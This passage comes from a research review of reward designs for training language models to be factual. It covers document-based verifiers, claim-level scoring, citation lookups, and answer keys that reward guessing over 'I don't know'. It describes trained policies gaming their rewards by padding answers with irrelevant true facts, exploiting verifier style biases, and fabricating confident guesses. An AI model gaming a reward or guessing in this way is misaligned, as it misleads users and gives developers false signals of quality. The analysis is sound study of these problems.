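The judge probably did much worse because it was asked about quality. In one example, Chen and colleagues corrected the factual error in an answer, and the judge's score rose by only 0.1, apparently because the judge gave more weight to how detailed the answer was. A judge told to look only for factual errors might have done better, even without documents. In the DPO experiment described earlier, GPT-4o-mini's reference-free factuality labels did make one model more truthful.

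Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the scale by giving the same verifier the same kind of documents and the same list of errors to look for, but having it rate from 0 to 10 its confidence that the answer contained no error. The policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles, and the trade-off between accuracy and usefulness got worse. Giving a language model documents evidently does not stop style from affecting its ratings. A yes-or-no verdict limits the damage because a change in style raises the reward only if it changes the verdict.

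Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by giving 1 to answers that scored at least 0.5, but training still made the answers less useful. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, so that true claims would not be penalized when the search found no evidence for them. The policy then produced accurate statements that were less relevant to the question. Only the version that judged the whole answer and allowed no contradictions avoided both problems.

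These variants show that the design of a document check matters a great deal, but all of them use documents. The experiment has no run in which Qwen3-32B answers the same yes-or-no question without the passages, so it shows that a well-designed document check reduces errors far more than a quality judge does, but not how much of the difference is due to the documents.

The pairs in the table's DPO row were also ranked by VeriScore, but only once, using answers from the untrained model. The error rate on long answers fell to 53.4%, whereas scoring fresh answers throughout training lowered it to 40.6%. Chen and colleagues explain that even the preferred answers in fixed pairs contained errors, which the policy then learned to imitate. Repeated grading seems worth the risk when answers are checked against documents, although Zhou's results supported labelling answers only once.

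### Why a share of supported claims rewards padding

Suppose an answer makes $T$ claims and the documents support $F$ of them, so that its VeriScore is $F/T$. If the policy adds another claim that has a probability $p$ of being supported, the expected score becomes

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1}, \qquad \text{which is greater than } \frac{F}{T} \text{ exactly when } p > \frac{F}{T}$$

Adding a claim that is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim raises the score, even if nobody asked for it. A biography with six supported claims and four invented ones scores 0.6. The developer wants the policy to delete the four inventions, but it could instead keep them and add ten well-known facts about the city where the man works, which would raise the score to 0.8 (16 out of 20). It could also cut the biography down to a single supported claim and score 1.

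Padding an answer does not increase its reward under the all-or-nothing check. If $P$ is the probability that an answer passes, adding a claim that the documents would contradict with probability $q$ lowers it to at most $P(1-q)$, assuming the risks are independent. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence does not change $P$. However, deleting claims can still raise the chance of passing, and an answer that asserts nothing receives the highest possible reward.

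What stops the policy from saying nothing is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Chen and colleagues prove that their reward makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. This follows from the exact solution given earlier for the trade-off between reward and drift. All passing answers have the same reward, so their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the starting model. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt fail the check, the share that fail at the optimum is

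$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, a failure rate of 60% would fall to about 36%. With $\beta$ at 0.003, the exponent is 333 and the failure rate would be practically zero. The trained models still made many errors on the test questions, so either the experiment did not reach the limit the theorem describes, or the limit did not carry over to new questions. The theorem also covers only contradictions that the verifier finds.

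Preserving the distribution of error-free answers can still make answers shorter on average, because short answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the documents. An answer with ten claims then passes 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims passes 21% of the time. If the starting model wrote both lengths equally often, about 74% of the passing answers would be short ones. Some of the fall from 30.0 to 13.6 claims per biography may have happened this way, without the policy learning to pick out its doubtful claims. But this would also have reduced the number of correct claims roughly in proportion, and that number hardly fell.

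Answers became too brief with $\beta$ at 0.001 but not at 0.003, so the strength of the penalty mattered more in practice than the theorem implies. However, the 2025 version of the paper lists 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run, which kept its answers useful, and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The comparison of the two values may have used the smaller model, or one of the figures may be a mistake. A developer who wants to reproduce the result would do better to tune the penalty than to copy a published value.

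### Paying for detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) kept the share of supported claims as the core of the reward and added other terms to counter padding and trimming. In an early experiment, their policy answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying it had few details about his work, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. They also imagine a model that gets an excellent accuracy score by answering every question with the same Wikipedia article.

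Their reward for an answer in the right format is

$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}\big(y\succ y_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term of the reward is close to the share of supported claims. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, increases with the number of supported claims, so an answer with thirty correct facts scores higher than an answer with one. The third adds a bonus $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the judge's preference adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, doubling the number of supported facts adds less than one percentage point of accuracy would.

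Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most accurate answers, with a chain of reasoning before each one. They then ran GRPO with different weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that need long answers. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model with the original.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
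|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

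Every version of the reward cut the number of unsupported claims by half or nearly half, except the one that rewarded detail most. When only accuracy was rewarded, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so answers did not become sparse, but they did become less relevant. Adding a bonus for detail reduced relevance further, because the policy earned the bonus with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. These statements also explain why the bonus raised accuracy.

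Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore chose the version with accuracy and relevance as their main model and set the weight on detail to zero. The relevance term, which stopped the padding, came from a learned judge with no documents. Adding it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. Documents can establish whether a claim about immigration law is true, but not whether it belongs in an answer about Leon Wildes, and an LLM judge is reasonably good at detecting when a claim doesn't belong. Using both may be safer than using a judge alone, since the judge may prefer an answer containing a persuasive falsehood, but the falsehood still lowers the share of supported claims.

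The win rates come from a learned judge, but any bias it has towards longer and more detailed answers cannot explain the result, because the policy trained for accuracy and detail gave more facts than the main model and won far less often. A more serious limitation is that these models were both trained and graded with VeriScore, although it used a different language model for each. No people checked the answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to the particular way VeriScore checks answers. The all-or-nothing experiment is less exposed to this problem because its training reward checked for contradictions, while its test of long answers used FActScore, which checks for support.

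The two studies also differ in how much repeated grading helped. Llama's share of supported claims reached 67.8% with DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore, nearly as high as the 69.7% it reached with GRPO on accuracy alone. In the Qwen3 experiment, the difference between the two methods was almost 13 points. The Llama models had all first gone through the same imitation stage, which raised the share from 45.0% to 55.9% by itself and may have already provided much of the gain that Qwen3 got from GRPO.

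Checking each claim also takes a lot of computation. The original version of VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the checking still used 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training. The all-or-nothing check reads each answer only once, using documents collected in advance.

Rewarding specific content is another way to discourage thin answers. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trains models that read retrieved documents before answering. It builds its reward from "nuggets", short pieces of information that a good answer should contain, and checks them across several sources. This training made answers cover a larger share of the relevant facts and stay more faithful to the documents. Only relevant nuggets count,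 so a model could not earn this reward with general facts about immigration law.

Giving the policy the documents changes what the reward teaches. A policy that can read the page that gives a person's birthday can satisfy the verifier by copying the date correctly, while one that answers from memory must either know the date or leave it out. Training with documents in view therefore teaches a model to use its sources faithfully, but success at this is weak evidence of whether the model would invent a date when it has no source.

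### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false statements in the reasoning before it. One response is to check the reasoning against documents too.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, did this sentence by sentence. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), uses questions that come with both a known answer and the relevant passages from Wikipedia. A small verifier model, HHEM-2.1, scores each sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is

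$$R(y)=R_{\text{answer}}(y)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $N$ is the number of sentences. A wrong answer can therefore outscore a right one. If the passages support three of four sentences and are silent on the fourth, a wrong answer gets 0.75. A right answer gets only 0.5 if the passages contradict two of its four sentences and are silent on the others.

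FSPO also changes how GRPO assigns credit. GRPO normally gives every word of a response the same advantage, but Li and Ng reverse its sign for certain sentences. If a response scores above its group's average but contains a sentence that contradicts the passages, training discourages that sentence while reinforcing the rest. If a response scores below average, training still encourages the sentences that the passages support. A sentence that the passages neither support nor contradict keeps the advantage of the whole response, so FSPO still reinforces a fabrication that the passages don't cover if it appears in an above-average response.

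Li and Ng trained on 2,000 such questions mixed with 8,000 mathematics problems. The reward for the mathematics problems used only the final answer. The table shows the share of responses rated truthful on TruthfulQA and on HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, and the share of correct choices on HaluEval QA.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before and after | HalluQA, before and after | HaluEval QA, before and after |
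|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2%, 58.4% | 39.5%, 52.0% | 48.0%, 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7%, 54.0% | 32.0%, 50.0% | 38.4%, 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4%, 41.1% | 12.2%, 42.0% | 36.7%, 67.1% |

The largest gains are on HaluEval QA, which is the weakest evidence about fabrication because Li and Ng used it to test whether a model can tell a correct answer from an invented one, not whether it invents answers itself. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models they compared, picked the correct answer out of two only 11.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It probably often failed to give a usable choice, so part of FSPO's gain on this test may come from following the format better.

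These before-and-after figures include the effect of the mathematics problems and the answer key, but Li and Ng also ran GRPO on the same mixture of questions with only the final answer rewarded. FSPO did better than this answer-only version on both HaluEval QA and a mathematics test throughout training. It also did better than a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but gave every word the same advantage. FSPO's responses were about as long as those from the answer-only version, but their reasoning was more factual. So checking against documents improved on using an answer key alone, and it helped to apply the scores to individual sentences.

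*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It used GPT-4o-mini to split the model's reasoning into single facts and check each one against retrieved reference material. The reward is the sum of the share of supported facts (0 to 1), a score for the final answer, and a point for correct formatting. A right answer scores 2, a refusal to answer 1, and a wrong answer −1.

Ren and colleagues tested two models on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. The question counts below are converted from the percentages they report. TruthRL, a rival method, scores final answers as right, declined or wrong without checking the reasoning.

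| Model and training | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | 234 | 61 | 5 |
| After KnowRL | 173 | 122 | 5 |
| After TruthRL | 183 | 113 | 4 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, before | 229 | 64 | 7 |
| After KnowRL | 181 | 113 | 6 |
| After TruthRL | 168 | 125 | 7 |

KnowRL reduced fabrication in the first model by turning 61 wrong answers, about a quarter of the total, into refusals, while the number of right answers stayed at five. But more than 97% of the answers the model still gave were wrong, so it was far from answering only the questions it could get right.

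Checking the reasoning does not seem to have contributed much, since TruthRL got nearly the same reduction with the first model and a larger one with the second. The way the reward is scored may explain this. A refusal with no supported facts in its reasoning scores 2, including the point for format, while a wrong answer with perfectly supported reasoning scores 1. A right answer reached through entirely false reasoning scores 3, the same as a refusal with perfect reasoning. The final answer therefore affects the score more than the reasoning does, except when all the responses in a group end the same way. Then, as may happen often on questions this hard, only the share of supported facts separates them.

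The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, may also have limited the result. It often gave undeserved credit as the grader in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Splitting a chain of reasoning into facts gives the verifier many chances to make such mistakes, and a policy can exploit this by finding the kinds of false statement the verifier tends to accept.

Checking reasoning looks more promising when the policy reads the documents. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compares models rewarded for reasoning that stays faithful to the material they retrieve with models rewarded only for the outcome. Rewarding faithfulness made the reasoning significantly more faithful and also improved performance on the task. The policy can earn this reward on every question because it has the evidence available, whereas KnowRL's policies had to recall the facts, which they could almost never do on SimpleQA.

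### Checking that a citation exists

Citations can be checked more simply. A program can look up the title, authors and year in a scholarly index and give a reward of 1 if they match a real record and 0 if they don't. This doesn't require interpreting a passage, so there is no language model that the policy could fool, and a made-up title in perfect academic style gets a reward of 0. Naboulsi suspected an incentive to invent references, which this check would remove.

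The check also treats missing evidence differently from the other rewards in this section. If eight retrieved passages do not mention a prize, the prize may still be real, because eight passages cover only a tiny part of what is known about anyone. A paper's absence from a good index is much stronger evidence that the paper is fabricated. A developer can therefore count a failed search as a fabrication, whereas applying that rule in the all-or-nothing check would penalize many true claims. This works best for recent journal articles. Indexes cover old books, local reports and unpublished theses less completely, so the same rule would penalize a model for citing some of those correctly.

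If the reward is the share of citations that exist, a policy can raise it by adding famous papers that have little to do with the question, just as it can raise VeriScore by adding facts about immigration law. If one false citation reduces the reward to zero, the safest policy is to cite nothing. A developer would need to reward useful citations separately, and deciding which ones are useful would again require either a learned judge or a comparison with the text of the source.

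A policy can also attach a real citation to an invented claim. Suppose it writes that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real trial of that drug that measured only blood pressure. The reference exists, so the lookup gives the full reward. To catch the error, a verifier has to retrieve and read the paper, so the reward again depends on how well a language model reads. Even strong models with web search often cite real sources for statements that the sources don't support. Training only on whether citations exist could make such errors harder to notice, because a reader who looks up the reference will find it.

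## Why an answer key can teach a model to guess

An ordinary answer key gives "I don't know" the same 0 as an invented date, whereas a policy that asserts nothing always passes the all-or-nothing document check. Under the answer key, a model that always guesses therefore gets more reward than an equally knowledgeable model that sometimes answers "I don't know". This is an objection to the third step of the argument for references, but not to rewards that score declining above a wrong answer.

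### What a lucky guess earns

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of 0-or-1 grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Vague answers also score 0 when the key requires an exact date. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would be true but earn no points, while "30 September" has a chance of earning one.

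Under this reward, GRPO can train a model to guess, as the earlier group of eight replies shows. One reply gave the correct date, five gave wrong dates and two were "I don't know". Suppose the correct date was a lucky guess. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.125, from each reply's reward, so before it divides by the standard deviation, the lucky guess gets 0.875 and each of the other seven replies gets −0.125. The six replies that gave a date total 0.25 (0.875 minus five times 0.125), and the two that declined total −0.25. Training therefore makes the policy more inclined to give a date, although five of the six dates were wrong.

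This reward can never favour abstention within a group, because abstaining scores 0, which is never above the group's average. If all eight replies fail, they tie and the reward changes nothing. Six random dates include the right one only about 1.6% of the time, so on most such questions the key neither encourages nor discourages invention. Li and Ng prove a related result for a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. Its reward is always zero, and so is the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights. An answer key therefore cannot directly correct a fabrication that the model gives every time.

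Lucky guesses are much more common in multiple-choice questions. With four options, six random guesses include the right one 82% of the time. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right choice as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to pick the right option for bad reasons, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. They trained models on two-option questions, changing only the wrong option, and tested them on ten-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 49.4% right after training with the weakest wrong options and 53.2% with the strongest. For Qwen2-7B the figures were 39.9% and 47.0%. A blind guess had the same 50% chance in every version, so the difference came from how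 easily the model could rule out the wrong option. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy and not fabrication, but their results suggest that better questions can reduce the reward for bad reasoning without any change to the scoring rule.

### Where the guesses come from

A reward can only encourage guesses that the model already produces. Kalai and colleagues trace these guesses to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. To make their argument, they compare producing a valid reply with recognising one.

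Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of plausible but false replies and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid ones, which includes "I don't know". Any model can serve as a classifier if we call a reply valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid replies from the training text and half false replies picked at random. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

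where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the question "is it valid?". The factor of two arises because each false reply makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, while the model must produce any false reply that passes with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The last term, $\delta$, is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between the probability that the model gives to the replies it classes as valid and the probability that the training text gives them. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise simply rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

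Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can classify it almost perfectly, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, in which many items seen only once suggest many never seen at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections that, with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, lower the bound to about 18%, minus $\delta$. Models seldom get country capitals wrong because those appear often in the training text.

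The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it explains invented birthdays better than popular myths, which a model can learn because people keep repeating them. It allows any division of replies into valid and false, unlike the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that it extends. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework does not define truth separately from the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

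The bound does not make fabrication inevitable after further training. As Kalai and colleagues note, a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It avoids errors by having a large $\delta$, since its output no longer resembles its training text. Later training can move a model toward this behavior if the reward allows it.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

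Kalai and colleagues also argue that fabrication survives later training because benchmarks reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces guessing can appear to make a model worse.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. The paper also tests a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree.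 This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right ones, so a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring rule in the question. Under a rule equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for a wrong one, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, because fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Frontier models of late 2025 still guessed too often, even when they were told the penalty for wrong answers.

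This part of the argument is about how developers select models, not directly about the rewards they train on. In a summary published by OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In a talk on the work, Vempala went further and said that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as errors, but the paper includes no measurements of training rewards. The proof about guessing does apply to any reward that scores answers as these benchmarks do. It does not establish how much of a commercial model's training uses such rewards, which would have to be measured.

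WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, is the only one of the ten benchmarks that doesn't mark answers right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues read its grading instructions as placing "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A learned judge following those instructions would also discourage models from saying they don't know.

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, criticises the proposed remedy of penalising confident errors more than the diagnosis. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing argues that the remedy could greatly increase costs, and that a chatbot which often admits it cannot answer would put off users, who like confident answers even when those answers are wrong. If Xing is right about users, a reward model trained on their ratings would also teach guessing.

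### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training on an answer key affects refusals. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, including mathematics problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all the aliens are.

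Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems written by people from 30% to 8%. The other three models refused 1% or less of these problems after training. None of the four had refused especially often before training.

Answering these problems involves a kind of fabrication, in which the model assumes information it wasn't given. In one competition problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues removed the information that the numbers start from 1, so more than one answer was possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

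One possible cause of the decline is that refusing earned zero reward. Another is that every training problem had an answer, so refusing was never correct. Shi and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Refusing an answerable problem still earned 0. The table shows the results with and without the unanswerable problems.

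| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% |

Three of the models refused much more often, but their accuracy in arithmetic fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. The smallest model, a mathematics specialist, needed a 30% share of unanswerable problems before it refused about 90% of the time. Models can evidently learn to abstain from an answer key if "I don't know" is sometimes the answer in the key.

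The gains on factual questions don't show that these models can recognise what they do not know, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on them. Two of the authors also checked a sample of the altered training problems by hand and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

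Tu and colleagues used factual questions that do have answers to compare ordinary chat models with models trained to reason at length. In the table, "shared accuracy" is accuracy on the questions that all models of the same family and size attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The families answered different numbers of questions, so the counts are comparable only within a family.

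| Model | Questions not attempted | Shared accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Same size, imitating a reasoning model | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Same size, imitating a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Same size, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
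| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The models trained by reinforcement learning left almost no questions unattempted, as the objection predicts. But unattempted questions fell just as far in the Qwen models that had only imitated written reasoning, with no reward for correct answers, so a reward for guessing cannot be the only immediate cause. It may still be an indirect cause, because those models imitated DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on answer keys, and they could have copied its tendency to answer rather than decline. Tu and colleagues note that similar side effects arise under RLHF, so they do not consider the problem unique to checkable rewards.

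The DeepSeek pair also complicates the objection. R1 declined far less often than V3, but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. R1 was only modestly accurate on the questions V3 declined. Whether R1 is the better model for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

Across three tests, Li and Ng found that all six reasoning models they studied hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts. Four of the six had been trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so most of these comparisons do not test reinforcement learning directly. In one of the tests, HaluEval, the model picks the correct answer from two options. This does not involve abstaining, so rewards for guessing cannot easily explain why the reasoning models did worse. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1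 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. This fits Atmakuru and Goyal's evidence that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false reasoning.

### Hallucination rates of released models

Much of the publicity about this concern came from commercial models. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The figures were 36% and 48% for o4-mini, and 47% and 16% for the older o1. If all these figures are shares of the whole set, o1 left about 37% of the questions without a definite answer, o4-mini 16% and o3 8%. On that reading, o3 got more questions right than o1 and also more wrong, because it attempted more of them.

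These figures are consistent with the idea that an answer key teaches guessing, but they do not establish it. OpenAI also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the comparison includes no model without such training. The later GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

The website Live in the Future lists rates for models from spring 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis.

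| Model | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

Of the questions that a model did not get right, the rate is the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 75%, although only 30% of its replies are wrong. The rate is a fairly direct measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of the three and also the highest score on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, so a more capable model does not necessarily guess less often in such cases.

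Newer models have since replaced all three, and their rates may be quite different. Developers do not disclose how they mix answer keys, learned judges and other rewards, so no ranking of released models can isolate the effect of one kind of reward. But all three companies presumably train extensively on answers they can check, so the range from 36% to 86% suggests that a developer's other choices matter a great deal.

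### Whether a learned judge would do better

Nearly all of this evidence compares a model trained on an answer key with the same model before that training, or with an ordinary chat model. The objection would count against references only if learned judges discouraged abstention less, which these comparisons do not test directly. They provide weak evidence that learned judges do, because chat models such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still left many questions unanswered after training on preferences. But the reasoning models' training differed in many ways besides the reward.

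The experiments that replaced a learned judge with an answer key also provide little evidence on whether a key teaches a model to guess. Wen and colleagues gave their policy no option to decline, and Zhou counted wrong sums but not refusals.

Under an answer key, a model gains $p$ on average by guessing instead of declining, where $p$ is its chance of being right. Under a judge that cannot check the facts, it gains the difference between the score for a plausible answer and the score for "I don't know", whatever the value of $p$. With the scores supposed earlier, 0.7 and 0.3, that difference is 0.4, so the judge would reward guessing more than the key does whenever the model has less than a 40% chance of being right. For a random birthday, where that chance is about 1 in 365, the gain from guessing would be about 150 times as large under the judge.

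Whether a learned judge encourages or discourages guessing, and how strongly, depends on what it has learned to reward, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests. An answer key of the kind discussed here can never encourage hedging, but it encourages guessing least on the most obscure questions, where almost any specific answer is a fabrication.

Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that models do not learn separately for each question when to answer and when to decline. They trained models only on mathematics problems, many of which the models had a good chance of solving, and afterwards the models seldom declined unanswerable factual questions either.

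## Paying for "I don't know"

A developer can make a plain answer key discourage guessing by penalising errors, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering and 0 from declining, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on recognition errors. With $c=1$, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With $c=3$, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues stated to four frontier models, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 75%. If the developer also rewards declining by an amount $a$, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$.

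In the earlier group of eight replies about a birthday, the plain key rewarded the six dates, five of them wrong, more than the two refusals. With $c=1$ the group's average reward is −0.5, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the right date gets +1.5, each wrong date −0.5 and each refusal +0.5. The dates now lose 1 point in total and the refusals gain 1, so training no longer reinforces guessing overall, though it still reinforces the one lucky guess.

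### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on this reward, with $c=1$. A language model compared each answer with the known one. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell shows the share of all questions answered wrongly, then the share answered correctly.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | Llama-3.1-8B, documents | Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | Qwen2.5-7B, documents |
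|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1%, 32.1% | 54.1%, 37.7% | 61.4%, 22.7% | 46.5%, 38.6% |
| RLHF | 57.8%, 20.7% | 49.6%, 42.9% | 62.5%, 21.8% | 45.6%, 41.8% |
| Plain answer key | 63.3%, 36.7% | 47.7%, 52.2% | 70.6%, 28.6% | 50.1%, 47.9% |
| Answer key, +1/0/−1 | 20.5%, 31.0% | 18.8%, 44.4% | 12.9%, 18.6% | 14.6%, 37.6% |

The plain key produced more wrong answers than RLHF in three of the four columns, and the key with a neutral score for declining produced far fewer than either. The RLHF row covers only one implementation of preference training, but the comparison suggests that how a reference-based reward scores abstention can matter more than whether the reward uses a reference.

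Llama without documents gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than it did with the plain key. But on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, it attempted 24% of the questions and got only a third of those right, so it would have scored higher under the rule by declining them all.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining on CRAG, the question set they trained on. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They recommend 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness score", but that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the reward with 0 for declining. A developer who gives more weight to errors could reasonably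 prefer 0.5.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar sweep on two smaller models, using medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". It tested them on only about 100 questions, so differences under 10 points may be noise.

| Pay for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: right, wrong, declined | Qwen3-4B: right, wrong, declined |
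|---|---|---|---|
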